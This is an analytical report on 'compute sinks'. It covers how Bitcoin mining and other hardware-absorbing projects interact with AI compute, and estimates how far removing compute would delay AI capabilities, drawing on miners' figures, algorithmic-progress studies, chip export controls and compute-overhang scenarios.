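Difficulty follows the price only loosely over such short periods. At the next adjustment, on 27 November, difficulty rose by 7.6 per cent to 145.09 trillion although the price had kept falling, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Luck in finding blocks typically moves the two-week figure by only about two per cent, so miners must have switched machines on. The network was then only seven per cent below its peak, although the coin was at less than half its record price. AI companies had taken over sites from some miners, but other miners had found power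 elsewhere.

Hash rate understates how much power miners gave up, though, because new machines do the same work with less electricity. The newer of Belov's two machines uses about 40 per cent less electricity per coin than the older one, so the network could return to its old hash rate and still leave many megawatts for AI.

Individual companies provide better evidence of AI's effect. Core Scientific mined 55 per cent fewer bitcoins in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The whole network grew by roughly half over that year, so a miner with unchanged machines would have mined about a third fewer. The rest of the drop implies that Core Scientific was running about a third less hash rate. Bitcoin was near its record and its average price was 88 per cent higher than a year earlier, so a falling price can't explain the cut.

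By the third quarter of 2026, Core Scientific had little reason to keep mining. It made a gross loss of $7.5 million on mining, while hosting supplied 92 per cent of its revenue at a margin of 60 per cent (채, 2026, *채굴은 750만 달러 매출총손실, 임대는 마진 60%…코어사이언티픽이 채굴을 버리는 이유*). It plans to stop mining by the end of the year.

Listed miners' figures suggest, very roughly, that AI may account for about a third of the network's decline. The network lost 114 EH/s between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, including a net loss of 49 at listed miners. Bitdeer, which makes its own machines, added 19. Cango lost 28 by retiring inefficient machines and leasing out others, which has little to do with AI. The other listed companies, several of which were converting sites, lost a net 40 or so, and the estimate attributes all of that to AI. The true share could be lower, since some of these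 companies would have cut back anyway at such prices. It could also be higher, because growth at MARA and American Bitcoin hides part of the cuts elsewhere and unlisted miners may have converted sites too.

AI companies can outbid miners for the sites they want, even when mining is doing well, but they don't want every site. Miners can use power in remote places or at odd hours because they can switch off without losing customers. If AI companies keep taking the best-connected sites, miners will probably move further towards power that AI companies have little use for.

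### What mining leaves behind

CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out AI chips, started as a compute sink, mining Ethereum on GPUs. Three commodity traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. After coin prices crashed in 2018, the company began renting out its GPUs for graphics and machine learning. It took its present name in 2019 and stopped mining at the Merge. In the second quarter of 2026 it invested $6.42 billion, according to TheEnergyMag.

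Mining gave CoreWeave practice in buying, powering and repairing thousands of GPUs, and led it to find other customers for them when mining paid badly. But mining didn't supply the hardware for its later AI business. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in volume only after CoreWeave had stopped mining, so CoreWeave had to buy those chips like everyone else.

CoreWeave did move into other miners' sites. By early 2026 the miner Core Scientific had switched on about 350 megawatts for CoreWeave and expected to reach about 590 megawatts by early 2027. With the same power per chip as the largest AI data centre, 590 megawatts would run about 375,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly one per cent of the world's stock. In July 2025 CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for the whole of Core Scientific, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October. Core Scientific has since leased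 out about 1.1 gigawatts in total, as much power as the largest AI data centre uses.

A miner that switches to AI can generally reuse its land, grid connections, substations and power contracts, which take the longest to get. The buildings are often unsuitable, because a typical mining hall is a shed with fans and AI machines need liquid cooling, fast networks and backup power. The conversion is expensive. TheEnergyMag counted $18.6 billion of capital spending in one quarter across 14 miners and AI companies. Six companies that already had hosting revenue spent nearly 15 times their combined revenue.

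Bitcoin miners have therefore helped AI unintentionally. They paid for grid connections when AI companies had little use for them, and AI companies can now rent those connections instead of waiting years for new ones. Miners may also have held some connections that AI could have used earlier, but few AI companies were looking for sites of this size before 2023. If someone built a project to soak up compute and slow AI, and it ran out of money, AI companies could end up using its grid connections too.

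A Bitcoin ASIC can't do AI work, so its owner has to move it to cheaper power, sell it or scrap it. American Bitcoin has to find another site for the 14.9 EH/s of machines that Hut 8 wants removed.

Graphics cards are more flexible, but most mining cards were too weak for serious AI work. Bitpro, the consulting firm that estimated Ethereum miners' purchases, thought miners could convert only 5 to 15 per cent of mining GPUs to AI, according to PC Gamer's *Cryptominers hope they can find a second life*. That share of the 14.2 million cards estimated from Bitpro's figures would be 0.7 to 2.1 million cards, which would suit small models and hobbyists' experiments. HIVE had owned many mining cards but still bought $66 million worth of GPUs from Nvidia for its new computing business.

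In 2025, Xing tested Nvidia's CMP 170HX, the mining card related to the A100, on AI work. Nvidia had deliberately slowed some of the card's arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, it managed 0.39 trillion operations a second, about one thirty-second of what the chip should reach.

The restriction mainly affected an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural networks consist largely of such steps. When Xing compiled the test programs to multiply and add separately, the speed rose to about 6.2 trillion operations a second, half the theoretical figure. In the 16-bit format, which AI uses more, the speed reached about 50 trillion in two unmodified benchmarks, but only about 6.3 trillion in PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models.

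Nvidia left the memory speed alone because Ethereum mining depended on it. Generating text with a language model also depends on memory speed, because the card has to read the model's parameters again for every token. Xing ran a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 170HX and compared its speed with that of an A100, scaled down for the 170HX's fewer processor blocks or slightly slower memory. The 170HX generated text at 39 to 78 per cent of the expected speed. It processed prompts, which takes more arithmetic, at only 14 to 45 per cent, even with the workaround. In half of the number formats, it used no more electricity per token than an A100 should.

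The card has only 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 or 80 on an A100, which restricts it to small models. Its connection to the rest of the computer carries only about one gigabyte a second, so a cluster of these cards would be very poor for training. They would also add very little computing power. If Nvidia sold 37,000 of them, the top of Xing's range, and each ran at 50 trillion operations a second, they would match fewer than 5,000 H100s.

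## How far less compute would delay AI capabilities

AI developers who lose hardware to a sink can still reach any given amount of compute, but later. How much later depends on how fast their compute is growing. The delay to AI capabilities also depends on how much developers can make up for the lost compute with better algorithms.

### From lost hardware to lost time

The delay formula from the section on the mining booms works for any yearly growth factor g and any fraction d of AI compute that a sink permanently takes away:

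delay = −ln(1 − d) / ln g years

The world's stock of AI compute has recently grown 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, so g = 3 is a fair estimate. The compute used to train the largest models has grown faster, about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Compute lost | Delay if compute grows 1.5-fold a year | Threefold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 days | 17 days | 12 days |
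| 25% | 8.5 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 20.5 months | 7.6 months | 5.2 months |

At today's rate of growth in AI compute, removing a quarter of the world's supply would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and delay AI capabilities by about three months. The delay would be nearly three times as long if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, so soaking up compute would work better after the AI boom than during it.

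In the formula, d is the share of compute that AI developers lose, which is smaller than the sink's own share whenever displacement is below one. Even if every chip came from an AI developer, the real sinks would cause very short delays. Bitcoin's whole reward could keep less than two per cent of the world's AI compute running, which would mean a delay of under a week. Pearl's network, at up to 0.4 per cent in November 2026, would mean a delay of little more than a day.

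### A single setback or slower growth

A sink that holds a constant share of compute causes a constant delay. If it puts AI developers three months behind in 2027, they will still be three months behind in 2037. If the sink stops buying compute, the delay shrinks. If total compute triples every year, a sink that starts with a quarter of it has eight per cent a year later, and the delay falls from three months to one. After another year, the delay is nine days.

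The delay keeps growing only if the sink takes a larger share of compute every year. To make AI compute double half as often, the sink would need two-thirds of all compute after two years and eight-ninths after four. AI developers would then be two years behind, but the sink would contain eight times as much hardware as all of them together, more than any coin or donor could fund.

A sink might also slow growth by discouraging investors. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors prefer to expand AI compute in steps and check the returns before they pay for the next step. It estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time from planning a model to releasing it, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Higher chip prices would make each step look less profitable, so investors might wait longer. But they would probably tolerate a large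 price increase, since AI companies kept raising their budgets in 2026 while the price of a common memory chip rose more than fivefold.

### How closely capabilities follow compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the AI succeeds at 50% of the time. AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

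Compute contributes twice in their model. Developers use some of it to train models and some to run experiments that lead to better algorithms:

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. The constant s measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and r measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If C and E both grow half as fast, Y also grows half as fast.

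For a one-off loss, the model gives the same delay as the formula above, because s and r affect the size of the loss and the speed of recovery equally. The delay would take time to reach its full length. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use, 0.454 for s and 0.95 for r, and threefold growth, losing a quarter of all compute would delay capabilities by about seven weeks through smaller training runs. The rest of the three-month delay would build up as researchers ran fewer experiments.

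Compute matters slightly less if researchers' work also improves algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues included researchers' work in the model, halving the growth of compute slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. With this change to the model, the delay from losing a quarter of compute falls to about 2.6 months.

They checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. Across 30 data points, time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it can't show that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, because the algorithms within each family were the same.

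Whitfill and colleagues also made a forecast from OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time by seven years. The delays are this long because the growth rate itself falls, which a compute sink could hardly achieve. The forecast also assumes that AI cannot rapidly improve its own software without more hardware.

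### Whether better algorithms need more compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If developers could keep making such gains with fewer chips, soaking up compute would do little to slow AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where the gains came from.

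They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Improvements described in other papers brought the total to less than a hundredfold, so most of the 22,000-fold reduction was still unexplained.

Much of the rest seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale.

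If later inventions work the same way, developers short of compute would benefit less from a new algorithm. They might also never notice its value, because it would look unimpressive in the small experiments they could run.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also stops at 2023, before developers taught models to reason at length, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as equivalent to about ten times as much training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that depend on scale and found them negligible. But it relied on published models, and newer models also used more compute, so the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate. Controlled experiments are better evidence of whether gains depend on scale, although nobody knows whether the next important algorithm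 will resemble the Transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how far this dependence could go, with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 200 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Halving T reduces capability to 2,500, a quarter of what it was.

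According to the same work, though, researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute became scarce, they might look for and find algorithms that help at a smaller scale, which would benefit developers with few chips.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that the answer depends on whether a developer wants the best model or one of a certain standard. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. More training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, so a company that wants the best model needs more compute. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold, so a company that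 needs only a certain standard can wait until such a model takes less compute to train.

The estimate that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the improvement may be too high. The best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 70B, and the training compute of the top model rises nearly 5,000-fold from there. GPT-4 came out in the same period, was stronger and used much more compute. If the comparison had started with GPT-4, compute would have grown less and might have explained less of the improvement.

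Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varied widely within the same company. Among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A developer that loses a quarter of its compute needs to become only a third more efficient to make up for it, but this gain must come on top of the progress it would have made anyway.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

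Developers with fewer chips could hire more researchers and plan their experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimate, called an elasticity of substitution, is based on how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute as compute became relatively cheaper. An elasticity well above one means companies can easily replace one with the other, while zero means they need the two in fixed proportions.

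"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, which measures how easily AI companies can replace one with the other. The estimate is 2.58 in one model and about zero in another. The first model counts raw compute, and its estimate implies that researchers can compensate for a shortage of it. The second counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those experiments become more expensive as the best models grow, and the estimate implies that researchers can't compensate for having less compute to run them.

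The data contain only 27 observations and don't include how much compute each company used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so the second result depends heavily on the assumption, as they acknowledge. The one-third figure may also be too low. In one calculation, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's compute, which would leave far more for experiments. The data are too poor to rule out either view.

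AI can now do some of this research, but it also needs chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI's contribution to research as physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. Under this model, a developer that lost a quarter of its chips, evenly across all uses, would lose a quarter of its AI researchers as well as a quarter of its experiments. Automation could therefore make research more dependent on compute.

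If AI systems become good enough at AI research, they might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Less compute would slow this too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. On that estimate, cutting compute by a quarter would lengthen a one-year explosion to nearly 15 months.

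### Chinese developers under chip controls

Chinese AI companies have had to work with scarce hardware for years because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Their models have become very good anyway. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it drew in January 2025. But the paper found that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming tasks as leading American models.

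These companies release their models' weights (the trained parameters), so comparisons of open and closed models roughly show how far behind the companies are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, although Amazon has far better access to chips.

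The gap between American and Chinese AI is much smaller than the delay formula would suggest. In a scenario that Forethought discusses, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 8 per cent before the two countries agree to limit AI. If compute grows threefold a year, the formula puts Chinese developers, working alone with a tenth of the American compute, about two years behind.

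However, Chinese developers can read published research, rent chips abroad, and train their models on the answers of more capable ones, a technique called distillation. It is much cheaper to follow a developer that has already found what works. A compute sink that slowed the leaders would leave everyone with less to copy, so China's success doesn't show that a worldwide shortage would be harmless.

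Some of these advantages are now disappearing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If releases came a year apart and each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall another six months behind its old schedule every year.

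That is a prediction from unnamed sources. Moonshot's rival Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One source partly blamed American companies' improved safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Because both measures are in force, nobody will be able to tell from the length of the delay how much of it was due to lost compute.

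Z.AI's response supports the view that scarcity encourages efficiency. It released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. But companies with plenty of chips can be just as inventive. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's advantage may partly reflect its focus on small models, which developers can improve with little compute by training them on larger models' output.

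### Who runs short first

Chip controls keep chips from particular companies, which leaves more for everyone else. A compute sink instead raises the price for every buyer, but any company that can pay still gets its chips.

The new rule seems to have had this effect within days. Data centres across Asia that had expected Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The rent for a B300, Nvidia's top GPU, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Meanwhile, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. For that money, a customer elsewhere could rent the server's eight GPUs for almost seven years.

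The rule may not explain the whole fall in rents. The head of Liquid Compute, the start-up that compiled the prices, said rents had already started to fall in October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the weeks before. Whatever the cause, American developers could rent chips more cheaply while Chinese developers were losing access. Controls can therefore slow some developers and help others, whereas a sink would not make chips cheaper for any AI developer while it lasted.

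Long contracts protect the largest developers from a general price rise at first, so it affects small users sooner. The price of renting a B300 GPU rose 70 per cent in the year to October 2026, mostly because of AI companies' own demand. A university group with $100,000 could rent about 22,000 GPU-hours at the start of that year and about 13,000 at the end.

Large developers can also give their biggest training runs a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that this could keep the compute for those runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total compute grew more slowly. New models might then appear on schedule, but algorithmic progress would later slow.

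A sink could therefore widen the gap between large and small developers before it delayed the most capable models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the gains from new algorithms grow with scale, small developers already benefit less from them. A small company that only needs a model of a given standard can use an open one, but that doesn't help a university group that wants to train its own models, perhaps to study how to make them safe.

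### Compute overhang

If a sink shut down, AI developers could use the compute it had held. If the world's compute tripled each year, a sink that held a quarter of it would release about three months' worth of growth at once. Developers would still need weeks to train new models on it, but governments and safety researchers would have less time to adapt than if the compute had arrived gradually.

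Forethought, a research organisation, describes a much larger overhang that could result from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for developing superhuman AI safely. The United States and China would pause software progress in about 2030 but keep building data centres. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the pause, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the agreement broke down in 2040 instead, it might take less than a day.

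No plausible sink could cause a tenfold jump in compute, because it would have to hold 90 per cent of the world's total. Releasing a quarter of the world's compute would give AI developers a third more than they had, and releasing half would double what they had. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that an intelligence explosion would be about 22 per cent faster in the first case, and 62 per cent faster in the second, than if the sink had remained.

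The more efficient developers became during the shortage, the bigger the jump would be when it ended. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suppose researchers double the quality of their algorithms to 200 while a shortage holds compute at 100. Capability stays at 10,000. If the sink then collapses and compute doubles, capability rises to 40,000.

A sink that runs on Bitcoin ASICs leaves no such overhang, but it also takes little from AI developers. To deprive them of accelerators, a sink has to hold accelerators, which its owner could later release. The overhang shrinks as the chips age. The owner could also destroy the chips and give up their resale value, although the fabs that made them would remain.

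How much an overhang matters depends on what would have happened without it. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. An overhang would be much worse if a lack of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion. Someone who thinks a few extra months of preparation could prevent a disaster might accept the risk of a sudden jump afterwards, especially if the sink could release its chips slowly.

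Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first, by stopping the construction of chips and fabs, and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add compute later if that turned out to be safer, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. A compute sink works against that plan because its purchases encourage manufacturers to build more fabs.
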